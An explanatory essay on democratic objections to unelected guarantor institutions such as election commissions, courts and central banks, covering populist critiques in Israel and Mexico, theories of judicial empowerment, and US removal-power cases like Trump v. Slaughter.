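# Democratic objections to unelected guarantor institutions, and the replies

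## What guarantor institutions are and why their legitimacy is disputed

A guarantor institution is an unelected public body with constitutional protection, meant to secure one specific constitutional rule that powerful actors are likely to break. The usual example is an election commission, which runs polling stations and counts ballots. Anti-corruption agencies, human rights commissions and auditors general are often guarantor institutions too. Costa Rica and India wrote their election authorities into their constitutions around 1950. South Africa went further in 1996 and gave a group of watchdogs their own chapter, chapter 9, which constitution-makers elsewhere in Africa and in South Asia have since copied.

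Lawyers often call these bodies a "fourth branch" because they do not fit within the legislature, the executive or the judiciary. The label is loose. American lawyers have long used it for regulatory agencies, and South Africa's Constitutional Court insisted in 1997, a year after the country adopted chapter 9, that no fourth branch existed. The legitimacy of these bodies is disputed because their unelected members can obstruct or overrule elected officials.

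### A rule that does not enforce itself

*Guarantor Institutions*, by the legal scholar Tarunabh Khaitan (2021), gives the most careful definition. It defines a guarantor institution as a tailor-made constitutional body that can act as well as speak, and that exists to give a credible and lasting guarantee to a norm that does not enforce itself.

The last element explains the other three. A norm enforces itself when the people with power are both willing and able to carry it out. The rule that a majority vote in parliament makes a law needs no guarantor, because the majority will enforce it. A rule protecting the opposition's rights in the same parliament does need one, because the majority gains by breaking it. Fair elections need one too, because the governing party writes the electoral law and controls the ministries that apply it, and it can use both to stay in power. In *Institutions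 Protecting Constitutional Democracy*, Mark Tushnet (2020) calls this a conflict of interest. If the opposition had the job instead, it would have the same incentive to cheat, and if government and opposition shared it, they would be tempted to shut out everyone else.

Judges alone cannot protect elections, because a court can annul a rigged electoral law with a written judgment but cannot staff thousands of polling stations or count the votes. An election commission can do both, which is what Khaitan means by the capacity to act. Most commissions also have some power to speak with authority. India's wrote a Model Code of Conduct for political parties and holds them to it, although the code lacks the force of law.

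"Tailor-made" means that the body has one job, though that job may be large. An anti-corruption agency, for example, may look into every office of the state. The drawback of specialisation is that staff will tend to give the rule they guard enormous weight and will seldom trade it off against other things a constitution protects.

The last element, "constitutional", separates a guarantor from an ordinary regulator. Regulators of water or banking may also be expert and fairly independent, and have a mixture of executive and judicial powers. A later essay, Khaitan's *A Fourth Branch of the State?* (2023), locates the difference in entrenchment, meaning protection from change by an ordinary majority. Both the rule a guarantor upholds and the guarantor itself must be entrenched. For many professional regulators, neither is. A welfare agency may serve an entrenched right while a government remains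 free to abolish the agency. More rarely, the body is entrenched but the rule is not, as with an appointments commission that must faithfully apply whatever hiring criteria the government of the day sets.

Many well-known election commissions fail this test. Michael Pal (2016), in *Electoral Management Bodies as a Fourth Branch of Government*, cites a count in which 53 per cent of democracies used an independent commission, but the commissions in Britain, Canada and Australia rest on ordinary statutes. In Canada, a single Act in 2014 replaced the chief electoral officer's open-ended appointment with a ten-year term for future holders, restricted what the officer could tell the public, and moved the investigator of electoral offences to another office. Khaitan accepts that long political practice can entrench a body where the law does not, and mentions Australia's commission as a possible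 example.

Under the definition, the rule that a guarantor institution protects need not be democratic. Khaitan counts Iran's Guardian Council, which protects the Islamic character of the state, as a guarantor. An institution can therefore be a guarantor whether or not it ought to have its power.

### Courts and central banks

Constitutional courts and central banks fit the definition badly, and scholars disagree about how to classify them. Khaitan excludes constitutional courts because they defend the whole constitution rather than one rule in it, and because they mostly issue rulings rather than take action themselves. In *Institutions Protecting Democracy*, Tushnet (2018) includes them because protecting the constitution is the function that matters in that account. Whether a central bank qualifies depends on the country. The US Federal Reserve operates under statutes that Congress can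 rewrite, so it is a regulator under Khaitan's test. South Africa's central bank has a stronger claim to being a guarantor institution because the constitution directly protects its independence.

The classification matters less to the dispute about legitimacy than one might expect. Kim Lane Scheppele's *Parliamentary Supplements (Or Why Democracies Need More Than Parliaments)* (2009) treats courts and central banks as two answers to the same weakness in parliaments, which respond to present pressure at the expense of later interests. Both bodies lack a direct electoral mandate and draw their members from a profession. They have also spread together. According to figures Scheppele cites, 54 countries changed their laws in the 1990s alone to make their central banks more independent, and only Malta made its central bank less so. Critics have made the same objection to all these institutions,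 including election commissions, though they made it first about courts.

### Bickel's difficulty

Alexander Bickel, an American constitutional lawyer, gave the democratic objection its classic form in *The Least Dangerous Branch* (1962). When unelected judges strike down a law passed by an elected legislature, they defeat the representatives of people living now, and so, Bickel wrote, "judicial review is a counter-majoritarian force in our system." The problem has been called the "counter-majoritarian difficulty" ever since. Bickel wanted to find a role for judges that could justify judicial review, not to abolish it.

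The argument depends on the partly empirical premise that what legislatures do is a fair proxy for what majorities want. Barry Friedman and Margaret Lemos, in *Dysfunction, Deference, and Judicial Review*, find it somewhat remarkable that Bickel relied on this premise in the early 1960s, when American congressional districts had very unequal populations. The premise looks no safer now. Friedman and Lemos report that between 1968 and 2016 a party that had not won the most votes controlled a state senate after 146 elections and a state house after 121. These figures seriously weaken the claim that every judicial veto in America thwarts a majority. They give much less support to an unelected body in a country whose parliament closely reflects the vote, and Friedman and Lemos deny that a distorted legislature automatically entitles judges to defer less.

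Bickel also considered the rejoinder that modern states are full of unelected officials and nobody minds. He replied that generals and administrators mostly answer to someone who won an election, and through that person "the line runs directly to a majority." This is a good reply for generals, but it strengthens the objection to guarantor institutions, because their designers deliberately keep them from answering to elected officials.

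A court that strikes down a statute blocks a majority that already exists, at least in parliament, whereas an election commission decides which ballots are valid and which names go on the roll before anyone knows what the majority is. Honest counting therefore cannot be counter-majoritarian. But commissions also make contestable rulings about who may vote, and those could be.

### Four objections

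"Unelected" and "unaccountable" tend to arrive together in political speech, often with "elitist" and "corrupt" close behind. They are separate complaints with separate remedies.

One objection is that nobody voted for the members of guarantor institutions. The standard reply is that elected politicians appointed them and so gave them an indirect mandate. Tushnet's definition of such a body, quoted by Yaniv Roznai (2025) in *We the Fourth Branch?*, includes some responsibility to the electorate, usually indirect. The strength of the mandate depends on how members are appointed. Tushnet (2021), in *Institutions for Protecting Constitutional Democracy*, describes a South Korean commission of nine, with three members each chosen by the president, the legislature and the supreme court. The three chosen by the court have only a distant link to the voters.

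A different complaint is that nobody can remove them. This is distinct from the complaint that they are unelected, since a prime minister can dismiss an unelected minister, while nobody could remove a president elected for life. Guarantor institutions usually attract both complaints. South Africa's drafters proposed that a simple majority in the National Assembly could dismiss the Public Protector, the official who investigates misconduct in government, but the Constitutional Court rejected the text because it gave the office too little protection. Dismissal now requires a finding of misconduct, incapacity or incompetence and a two-thirds vote. Defenders find such protection acceptable, and *Guarantor (or the So-called “Fourth Branch”) Institutions* (2025) compares the members to trustees rather than agents.

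Another objection is that guarantor institutions violate political equality. Democracy gives each adult one vote of equal weight, but a member of one of these bodies has far more power. In 2009 the nine judges of South Korea's Constitutional Court considered a ban on distributing user-made online content before the official election campaign. Five thought the ban unconstitutional, but the constitution requires six, so it stood. One more judge's vote would have overturned an electoral law passed by the legislature, and no ordinary citizen had that much influence. Making judges easier to dismiss would not meet this objection, because they would still have more power than other citizens while in office.

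The charge of capture is that a party, faction or industry controls the body, so it is not independent at all. Pal distinguishes two ways this happens. Sometimes the founders build partisan control into the body's design. The US Federal Election Commission, for example, has equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and no members to represent small parties or independents. In other cases the body starts out impartial, and politicians later gain control of it by choosing loyal members, shortening terms or cutting the budget. India's constitution long left the choice of election commissioners to the president, acting on the government's advice, so in effect a prime minister who would face the next election chose the people who would run it.

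The objection that guarantor institutions can be captured is in tension with the objection that their officials cannot be removed. The usual remedy for capture is more insulation from politicians, which is what critics of irremovable officials dislike. Tushnet lists both too much independence and too much accountability among the dangers of these bodies. A critic who raises both objections may well be right about a particular institution, but needs to explain which problem to fix first.

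### The ladder of powers

How much any of this matters depends on what the body can do. Its powers over elected officials form a rough ladder.

| Power | What the body does | What elected officials can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Publishes findings and criticism | Answer them or ignore them |
| Investigate | Gathers evidence, with or without cooperation | Go on governing under scrutiny |
| Suspend | Halts a decision or an official for a time | Wait, or contest the halt |
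| Veto | Blocks a law or decision | Find a larger majority, where the constitution permits |
| Remove from office | Ends an elected person's tenure | Fill the vacancy |

An institution's lack of an electoral mandate hardly matters when it can only criticise or report. Anyone may criticise a government, and an auditor needs no mandate to publish a true account of its spending. Blocking a law is harder to defend, because unelected officials then override elected ones. Removing an elected president is harder still, because it cancels the result of a vote.

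Irremovability matters more when mistakes are harder to repair. If the auditor is wrong, ministers can publish a rebuttal and carry on. A wrongful suspension does its damage before anyone can lift it, especially in the weeks before an election. A mistaken veto may last until the body reverses it or the country amends its constitution, and a politician wrongly removed may never recover the lost years.

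Costa Rica's Supreme Electoral Tribunal is an example of unequal say that can be measured in votes. According to Pal, if the tribunal objects to a change in electoral law, the bill needs two-thirds of the legislature to pass. With all 57 deputies present, an objection raises the threshold by nine votes, from 29 to 38. Within six months of an election, an objection blocks the bill outright. A report would leave the threshold at 29 and could affect the result only by changing deputies' minds.

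The more powerful a guarantor institution is, the more harm it can do if captured, and the greater the reward for capturing it. A party that controls an auditor can keep it silent, but one that controls a body with the power to disqualify its rivals could gain an election victory. Tushnet notes a suggestion that the constitutional courts of Germany and Israel, which can keep parties off the ballot, have taken care to exclude only parties with small followings.

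The ladder is only a guide, because a power may be weaker or stronger in practice than on paper. In 2014 South Africa's Public Protector, Thuli Madonsela, found that public spending on President Jacob Zuma's private residence far exceeded any security need, and told Zuma to repay the excess. Zuma treated this as advice and refused, and a parliamentary inquiry controlled by his party found no fault. Madonsela's instruction had no practical force until the Constitutional Court held that it was binding and that Zuma had breached a constitutional duty by failing to comply. The ladder also leaves out the main job of an election commission, which is counting votes. Counting votes is not a check on anyone, but whoever can falsify the count can decide who governs without suspending, vetoing or removing anyone.

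### The right to rule and being accepted

"Legitimacy" has two meanings in this debate. An institution has normative legitimacy if it has the right to rule, and sociological legitimacy if people accept that it has that right. An opinion poll is evidence of acceptance but cannot show that the institution has the right. Even if a philosophical argument establishes the right, people may not be persuaded.

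On Khaitan's account, a guarantor has a rightful claim only if the norm it protects is itself legitimate and its design makes it reasonably good at protecting that norm. A democrat can therefore reject Iran's Guardian Council however efficient it is. Acceptance, on the same account, probably requires the confidence of the current winners and of at least some of the parties that lost. Good results help, but an article on central banking from the Cato Institute argues that they are not enough, because policy in every field sometimes fails badly and an institution then needs another source of support. The article suggests that this support can come from a design that fits the society's deepest political values.

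India's election commission shows how the two can come apart. For decades governments took and left office on its counts, which is about as strong a sign of acceptance as politics offers. Yet India's Supreme Court eventually held, as the Supreme Court Observer, which follows that court's work, recounts, that leaving appointments to the president for want of any legislation was unconstitutional. As an interim measure it put the choice in the hands of the prime minister, the leader of the opposition and the chief justice. The commission had been accepted all along with a flaw in its title. (A flaw in how members get their seats is not a total lack of right, so the example is imperfect.)

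Madonsela's office, by contrast, had the law on its side, as the Constitutional Court confirmed, but President Zuma and the governing party's majority in parliament would not accept its finding. Much of the public did, which shows that an institution can be accepted by some groups and not by others. Zuma resigned in early 2018, after a further inquiry by the Public Protector's office, street protests and growing dissent among the party's backbenchers.

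## The populist case that independent bodies serve an elite

Populists charge that independent bodies belonged to an elite from the beginning. This is a more sweeping charge than that an initially impartial body later fell under a party's control. Populism is the view that politics sets a pure people against a corrupt elite and that the people's will should prevail, so populists have reason to distrust unelected officials. But the charge could be true even if populism is mistaken, and some of the best evidence for it comes from scholars whose arguments do not depend on populism.

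### Israel and Mexico

On 4 January 2023, six days after Benjamin Netanyahu's right-wing coalition took office in Israel, Justice Minister Yariv Levin announced a plan to curb the courts. In the speech, reported in Israel Today's *Top Priority*, he said that Israelis go to the polls and "time after time, people we didn't elect choose for us," and that many parts of the public do not find their voices heard in the judicial system. Globes' *Levin* (2023) reports that he spoke the following week of "a minority that forces its values on the majority" by controlling the judiciary. When the president of the Supreme Court attacked the plan, Levin told Israel National News that the court was behaving like a party that had not run in the elections.

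Supporters of the plan also argued that this minority keeps its hold because sitting judges can in effect choose their own successors. The Hudson Institute (2023), an American think tank, set out this argument and said that the court has a left-wing majority in a country that votes for the right and centre.

In Mexico the left made a similar case, mostly against regulators and watchdogs. In February 2024 President Andrés Manuel López Obrador proposed abolishing a group of constitutionally protected autonomous bodies. According to a committee report from the lower house, the Cámara de Diputados' *Dictamen de la Comisión de Puntos Constitucionales*, he argued that the bodies lacked democratic legitimacy because earlier governments had created them in response to the sale of state companies and the advice of international organisations. He also argued that they had protected private interests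 and that some existed to co-opt academics, politicians and business circles. El Cronista's *Esto es lo que gastan los organismos que el presidente quiere eliminar* quotes him saying more bluntly in public that they were no use to the people and served minorities. A constitutional reform published in December 2024 abolished seven of them (Ramírez Sánchez and Solano Moreno, 2025, *Administrative Simplification and Recentralization of Power*).

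The two movements have different elites in mind. Levin's is a legal establishment with left-wing values, and López Obrador's is private business together with the experts who smooth its way. The argument is otherwise much the same, and it needs five premises:

1. Members of independent bodies come mostly from one class and share its outlook.
2. They owe their seats to past majorities or to each other, and not to today's voters.
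3. They block policies that most voters now want.
4. They do this because of their outlook or interests, and not because the law requires it.
5. When such a body and the present majority conflict, the majority should win.

All but the last of these claims are empirical. Biographies and appointment records can show much about who the members are and who chose them. Past majorities will nearly always have chosen some of them, because members serve long terms, and designers intend this effect.

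It is harder to establish what voters want. In a speech reported by Israel National News, Levin called the November 2022 election "the real referendum" and said that over two million citizens had voted for legal reform. But people vote for a party for many reasons. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, the commitment to put judicial reform ahead of everything else appeared in the agreements that the winning parties signed with each other.

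The premise about motives is the hardest to test, because a judge who dislikes a law may still be right that it is unconstitutional. A test would have to compare how the same body treats similar measures from governments of the left and the right. The main example in the Mexican proposal falls well short of this. The proposal complains that the energy regulator granted generating permits to private firms in an irresponsible and disorderly way after 2013. But a reform that year had opened the sector to private investment, so the regulator was at least partly carrying out the policy of an earlier elected government. That supports the complaint about past majorities more than the complaint about bias.

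### Elites who expect to lose

In *The Political Origins of the New Constitutionalism* (2004), the political scientist Ran Hirschl offers a theory of why past majorities would hand power to judges. He argues that the usual explanation, that democracies learned from the Second World War to protect rights against majorities, cannot account for the timing. Canada adopted its charter of rights in 1982, New Zealand its bill of rights in 1990 and Britain its Human Rights Act in 1998, and the war does not explain why they did not act a decade or two earlier.

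Hirschl's alternative is the "hegemonic preservation" thesis. A governing elite sees groups it used to dominate gaining ground in elections. While it still has the votes, it moves contested decisions to the courts, where it expects its preferences to fare better. Business joins in because constitutional rights tend to protect property and limit the state, and senior judges join in because they gain influence and prestige. The bargain is attractive only if the courts have a reputation for impartiality, the elite largely controls appointments, and the judges' rulings predictably match its values.

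South Africa is Hirschl's most telling case. Leaders of the National Party, which ran the apartheid state, rejected a bill of rights until the late 1980s, arguing that Afrikaner tradition put the state before the individual. Within a few years, as majority rule approached, white political and business leaders came to support one, and the country had an interim bill of rights by 1993. The elite and its professed tradition were the same, but it now faced losing power. Hirschl reads Mexico's 1994 judicial reform similarly. The party that had long ruled the country strengthened the Supreme Court and revised its appointments six years before losing the presidency.

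In Israel, an informal alliance of leading politicians passed two Basic Laws in 1992 that protected certain rights and opened the way to judicial review. Hirschl describes them as defending the preferences of a secular middle class against religious and other challengers. Levin alleges something similar. But the alliance included members of his own party, Likud, which was then in government.

The South African case exposes a weakness in the thesis. The African National Congress also accepted a strong court, although it expected to win. Hirschl suggests that it wanted to reassure investors and prevent capital flight. That may well be right, but a theory that attributes support for courts both to fear of losing and to the worries of those about to win is hard to refute. Hirschl admits that the article has no room for full proof. The earlier study behind it, *The Political Origins of Judicial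 Empowerment through Constitutionalization* (2000), covers four countries that all adopted such reforms (Israel, Canada, New Zealand and South Africa), so it cannot show how often a threatened elite leaves the courts alone.

### Insurance for the losing side

Ginsburg (2002), in *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts*, also starts from self-interest but reaches a friendlier conclusion. The people who write a constitution will soon face an election under it. If they might lose, they will want somewhere to challenge the winners, and a court is a cheap way to provide it. Ginsburg calls this the insurance model and reduces it to an inequality. Drafters will choose judicial review when

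p × L > A

where p is the chance that they lose the election, L is what losing would cost them without a court, and A is what they expect to suffer from judges who do not do as they would like. Suppose a party puts L at 100 and A at 30. It will want a court if it thinks its chance of losing is above 30 per cent. If it trusts the judges to share its outlook, A might fall to 10, and any risk of defeat above 10 per cent would be enough. Hirschl's elites are in the second position, since they have friends on the bench and can buy their insurance at a discount.

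If the insurance model is right, the strongest courts should appear where no party dominates. A rival theory holds that courts let a strong party bind itself and reassure the weak, which would make them strongest where one party dominates. Ginsburg compared the design of constitutional courts in eighteen post-communist countries with the strength of the largest party in each legislature, and found that powerful and independent courts went with divided or deadlocked politics. Eighteen countries is a small sample for a regression, but Ginsburg and Versteeg (2014), in *Why Do Countries Adopt Constitutional Review?*, later tested competing theories on 204 countries from 1781 to 2011. They again found that domestic electoral politics drove adoption, and found no general evidence that ideas, federalism or the spread of international norms did.

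This counts against the view that constitutional courts grew out of disinterested concern for rights. It only partly supports the populist case, because insurance can protect more than one side. South Korea got a strong court in 1988, when three parties of about equal strength were deadlocked and none could know which of them would need it. That court is hard to describe as one elite's private refuge. The Israeli reform fits the populist account much better, and the two scholars agree on this. Ginsburg, too, writes that judicial review there protected the values of a "secular, Ashkenazi elite" (Ashkenazi Jews are those of central and eastern European descent).

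Even when an elite sets up a body to protect itself, others may come to use it. France's constitutional council began in 1958 as a means for Charles de Gaulle to restrain parliament, and ordinary citizens and opposition deputies could not bring cases. In 1974 President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing opened the council to minorities in parliament because his own party was small and likely to need protection later. Opposition groups of all kinds have used it often since.

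Both scholars work mainly on courts, but they extend the reasoning to central banks, citing research that found politicians grant more independence when they expect to leave office soon. It is less clear how far the reasoning holds for election commissions, since an honest count benefits everyone who might win, including a party that fears defeat.

### Political and economic populism

Even if an independent body is biased, whether voters may abolish it could depend on what it does. Writing for Project Syndicate in 2018, the economist Dani Rodrik distinguished political restraints on a government, such as independent courts and free media, from economic ones, such as autonomous regulators, independent central banks and global trade rules. Rodrik thinks populist attacks on political restraints are almost always harmful, because a government that controls the judiciary and the press can prolong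 its own rule and turn elections into a smokescreen. Rodrik argues that populism is sometimes justified when it targets economic restraints.

Voters can throw out a government that takes over the setting of electricity prices and makes a mess of it, but perhaps not one that takes over the counting of votes. This limits the premise that the present majority should always win, because a majority that rigged the next election would deny the same right to later majorities.

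Mexico's seven bodies fall on both sides of Rodrik's line. Some dealt with telecommunications. Another dealt with public access to official information, according to MVS's *Ricardo Monreal* (2024), in which the governing party's leader in the lower house defends the abolition by arguing that the bodies had become a "fourth power". The case for returning telecommunications to a ministry is respectable, but it does not apply to the transparency watchdog, whose work helps voters find out what the ministry has done. Most guarantor institutions are on the political side of the line, so Rodrik's partial defence of populism gives little support to abolishing an election commission. It gives more support to critics of an entrenched central bank.

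### The claim to be the people

The best-known reply to populists comes from the political theorist Jan-Werner Müller, who defines them by their claim that they alone represent the people. In his account, criticising elites does not make someone a populist, since most opposition parties do that. *Destroying Democracy for the People* (Cole and Schofer, 2023) draws on Müller's work to explain that if a leader embodies the people's single will, then anyone who obstructs the leader obstructs the people. By that logic, an independent body that rules against the government cannot simply have disagreed in good faith.

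Someone who thinks this way has little reason to want an impartial body. The second part of the reply is that populists who win office usually keep the independent bodies and fill them with loyalists. Poland's Law and Justice party, for example, passed a law in 2017 to force two-fifths of the Supreme Court's judges into retirement and replaced them with its own people. The Israeli plan would also have kept the court, but according to the Center for Israel Education (2023), it would have given the government control of judicial appointments and let parliament override the court's decisions. The economist Barry Eichengreen has said that voters who let a leader sweep independent institutions aside allow him "to repopulate the swamp rather than draining it".

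Mexico is an exception to the pattern. López Obrador wanted to close the bodies. Under the original proposal, the energy ministry would take over most of the energy regulator's powers, and the state electricity company would set the tariffs for the electricity it sells. México Evalúa, a Mexican policy group, said the real purpose was to concentrate power in the executive (Energía Debate, *Extinción de órganos reguladores, solo pretexto para debilitar contrapesos*).

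### What populists in office do to checks

Cole and Schofer tested the claim about conduct using data from roughly 100 countries between 1990 and 2017. To reduce arguments about who is a populist, they combined three existing lists and kept the 32 leaders or parties that appeared on at least two. These include Netanyahu on the right and South Africa's Jacob Zuma on the left. They compared each country with itself over time, which removes the effect of anything fixed, such as its region or colonial history. The table gives the estimated change, in standard deviations, for each additional year that a government of each type stays in power.

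| Outcome | Left-wing populists | Right-wing populists | Other left-wing governments | Other right-wing governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean elections | −0.10 | −0.07 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Checks by the legislature | −0.16 | −0.10 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Checks by the courts | −0.12 | −0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Press freedom | −0.11 | −0.10 | +0.01 | 0.00 |

The small yearly losses in judicial checks add up to an estimated loss of more than a full standard deviation over ten years under populists of either kind, and nothing comparable happens under other governments. The ten-year figure is partly an extrapolation, because few populists last that long. Cole and Schofer found no sign that elections, courts, legislatures or the press were already failing in the three years before each populist took office, which weighs against the explanation that populists simply win where institutions are in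 decline.

The Tony Blair Institute's *The Populist Harm to Democracy* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler method. It counts 46 populist leaders or parties that held office in 33 democracies from 1990 to 2018. About 23 per cent of populists presided over significant democratic backsliding, against 6 per cent of other elected leaders. Half of the populists amended or rewrote the constitution. The threshold for backsliding was low, a fall of one point on a scale from −10 to 10, yet more than three-quarters of populists did not cross it. The true share who damaged democracy is probably higher than 23 per cent, because the index had not yet recorded any decline in Hungary.

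The two studies seem to conflict on one point, but they measured different things. The Tony Blair Institute found that populists had only a small effect on the rule of law, and that the effect disappeared in some versions of the analysis. Its measure covered police, contracts and property as well as courts, while Cole and Schofer's concerned whether the executive respects the constitution and obeys judges. The two measures can differ because a government can pack the court that reviews its own decisions without interfering with the commercial courts.

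These results should be discounted somewhat. The two studies are not independent, because the second supplied one of the three lists used in the first. The second study defines populists partly by their belief that nothing should stand in the way of the people's voice, so it is not very surprising that such leaders weaken checks. The scores for courts and elections also rely heavily on the judgement of country experts, and a populist could fairly object that those experts belong to the class populists distrust. Still, a circular definition would not explain why the damage grows with each year in office. The studies also do not record whether populists packed a body or closed it, so the claim that they usually pack bodies rests on individual cases.

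Cole and Schofer also found that left-wing populists did much of what they had promised, which populists can cite in their favour. Inequality fell under them, and redistribution grew about five times as fast for each year in office as it did under other left-wing governments. Jarosław Kaczyński, the leader of Law and Justice, defended the party's court appointments as a way to stop legal obstacles to a fairer economy. The study estimated the effects on courts and redistribution separately, so it does not show whether weaker courts made the redistribution possible. Other left-wing governments achieved some redistribution with no measurable harm to the courts.

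### A biased accuser and a biased court

Müller's reply gives good reason not to trust populists with the remedy, but it does not answer the charge. If a court's members come from a narrow class and favour it, that remains true even when the person pointing it out wants to pack the court. The accuser's interest is a reason to look for better evidence, which Hirschl and Ginsburg provide on the origins of some courts. Evidence about how judges decide cases today would have to come from their rulings. People can also make the complaint without claiming to be the only voice of the people, as religious Israelis or poor Mexicans might if they found nobody like themselves on the bodies that govern them.

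Taken literally, the complaint supports appointing a wider range of members. Levin promised a judicial system that "reflects the whole people", but a coalition with just 64 of the 120 seats in parliament would have controlled the appointments. Germany comes closer to that goal by requiring a two-thirds majority for appointments to its constitutional court, so government and opposition have to agree. But Ginsburg reports that the three main parties came to treat the court's seats as theirs to divide. This kept either of the two largest parties from dominating the court, though it left a new party dependent on the goodwill of the established parties it was campaigning against.

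## The case for control by an elected president

A more representative court or commission would still have members whom nobody could easily dismiss, and some democrats think this is the real defect. They think an official may use executive power, the power to carry out and enforce the law, only if an elected president can dismiss that official at will. They argue that voters choose the president and the president answers for the whole executive, so an official who is safe from dismissal is not accountable to voters. The argument does not depend on a corrupt elite or on doubts about the officials' honesty or skill.

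The case for presidential control became American constitutional law on 29 June 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. By six votes to three, the justices overruled *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, the 1935 decision that had let Congress protect the heads of many regulatory agencies from dismissal. Those agencies are not guarantor institutions under Khaitan's definition, because they rest on ordinary statutes. But if the democratic argument for presidential control is sound, it also counts against bodies that a constitution protects.

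### Two dismissals, ninety years apart

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces American competition and consumer law. It has five seats. Commissioners serve seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. By statute, the president could dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

When Donald Trump began his second term in January 2025, the commission had three Democrats and two Republicans. He named a new chair, and the old one resigned a few weeks later, as is customary, leaving two members from each party. In March he fired the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of any of the faults listed in the statute. Trump had first nominated Slaughter in 2018, and the Senate had confirmed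 her unanimously.

Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which considered themselves bound by *Humphrey's Executor*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), Trump dismissed dozens of officials who had similar protection, and members of at least eight agencies went to court.

The earlier case also began at the FTC. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt fired William Humphrey, a conservative Republican who had five years left to serve. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for back pay. The Court ruled unanimously for the estate. It reasoned that the FTC had no executive power. The commission's work was "quasi-legislative" when it filled in the details of statutes and "quasi-judicial" when it judged complaints, so its members needed to answer only to Congress and the courts.

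In his concurrence in *Slaughter*, Justice Neil Gorsuch thinks Humphrey's career is evidence against the ideal of neutral expertise. Humphrey seems to have got his FTC seat mainly through party loyalty, and he had close ties to lumber interests that an FTC investigation had embarrassed. Protection from dismissal does not keep such a person out of office, and it makes him harder to remove.

### From one president to dismissal at will

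Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, started from the words of Article II of the Constitution, which vest "the executive Power" in a single president. The delegates who drafted the Constitution in 1787 considered and rejected an executive council, because they wanted the executive to act with speed and energy and voters to know whom to hold responsible. Alexander Hamilton warned that a plural executive "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility", because its members can blame one another until the public cannot tell who deserves punishment.

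One person cannot carry out every law, so the president needs officers. Roberts argues that they use the president's power and answer for it only if the president can dismiss them. Otherwise an official could use that power against the president's wishes, and voters would blame the president for something he could not have stopped. James Madison told the first Congress in 1789 that officers should depend on the president, "and the President on the community."

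Roberts then had to show that the FTC uses executive power. It writes rules with the force of law, decides cases in-house and sues companies on behalf of the United States, under some 80 statutes. In 2025 one of its lawsuits ended in a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon. These powers went beyond what the old label of "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" work described, and the majority held that Slaughter had been the president's subordinate.

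Roberts also denied that independence takes an agency out of politics. He quoted a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, now a justice, who dissented in this case. Kagan wrote that shielding administrators from the president tends to increase Congress's authority over them. If so, the commissioners still have to please members of Congress whom most voters could not name.

Lawyers call this view the unitary executive theory. *A President Unbound*, a critical article in the California Law Review, notes that Chief Justice William Rehnquist explicitly rejected it in a 1988 case about independent prosecutors.

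### What the dissent disputes

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, argued that having one president does not settle whether that president may fire everyone. The only removal power the Constitution mentions is impeachment, which belongs to Congress. Hamilton strongly favored a single executive, yet he wrote during the ratification campaign that the president would need the Senate's consent to "displace" an officer. Roberts replied that Hamilton may have meant "replace". The 1789 debate was about whether the Senate had to agree to dismissals. Sotomayor quotes Saikrishna Prakash, a scholar broadly sympathetic to presidential power, who concluded that Congress did not then give up its right to limit the grounds for dismissal.

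The history is more mixed than either opinion suggests. Madison told Congress that it had no right to diminish the president's executive power. But from 1887 onwards Congress repeatedly created commissions whose members the president could not freely remove, and more than a dozen presidents accepted this.

Sotomayor's answer on accountability matters more outside the United States. She accepts that officials should respond to elections, but thinks a constitution may also value continuity and impartiality. She also points out that presidents already had a good deal of control. They chose the FTC's chair, influenced its budget and could dismiss a commissioner who neglected the job. The commission's priorities changed noticeably between the Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden administrations, so voters who elected a new president were already getting a different FTC. Dismissal at will adds control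 over individual decisions, including whether to pursue a particular company.

Roberts replied that Slaughter's position had no limit, since it would let Congress put the environment agency or most of the Justice Department outside the president's control. Sotomayor answered that Congress had done nothing like this in ninety years and that courts could step in if it did. Her answer is reassuring in practice, but it implies that Congress's power must have some limit.

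Elected legislators passed these protections and elected presidents signed them. Ironically, six judges with life tenure struck them down in the name of accountability to voters, using the kind of judicial review Bickel called counter-majoritarian. Roberts can answer that politicians may not bargain away what the Constitution gives to the president, but that answer relies on the Constitution's authority, not on what voters or their representatives wanted.

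### The exception for the Federal Reserve

On the same day, the Court protected another official, Lisa Cook, from Trump. Cook is a governor of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, and her term runs to 2038. On 20 August 2025 the director of a federal housing agency published a letter accusing her of mortgage fraud, alleging that in 2021, before she joined the Fed, she had claimed two homes at once as her main residence. Trump called for her resignation within half an hour. Five days later he announced her dismissal, the first time in the bank's 111 years that a president had tried to fire a governor.

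In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court voted five to four to leave Cook in office while her lawsuit continues. It ruled on the narrow ground that the statute allows dismissal only "for cause", and Trump had not given her proper notice of the evidence or a chance to respond. The majority added that "cause" must mean something substantial, judged by how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job. It did not decide whether the accusation was true or would amount to cause. Only Roberts and Brett Kavanaugh joined the majority in both cases.

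If officials are legitimate only when a president can dismiss them, the Fed should have been an easy case for Trump. The Fed's interest rate decisions affect almost every voter. It can also seek penalties of up to $1 million a day, which looks like executive power by the test Roberts applied to the FTC. Roberts gave two kinds of reason for treating the Fed differently.

One reason is historical. Congress chartered national banks in 1791 and 1816 and kept both largely free of presidential control. The president appointed only five of the second bank's 25 directors, and private shareholders chose the rest. The other reason is practical. A government that controls the money supply is tempted to create a short boom that harms long-term growth, and even the suspicion that it is doing so can damage confidence. During the Revolutionary War, Congress printed so much money that its currency became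 almost worthless.

The practical reason for the exception is a good one, but little of it is specific to money. Defenders of guarantor institutions make the same argument about elections and corruption inquiries, and suspicion can ruin confidence in a vote count as easily as in a currency. Only the historical argument limits the exception to central banking, and Sotomayor asked why history should limit it that way.

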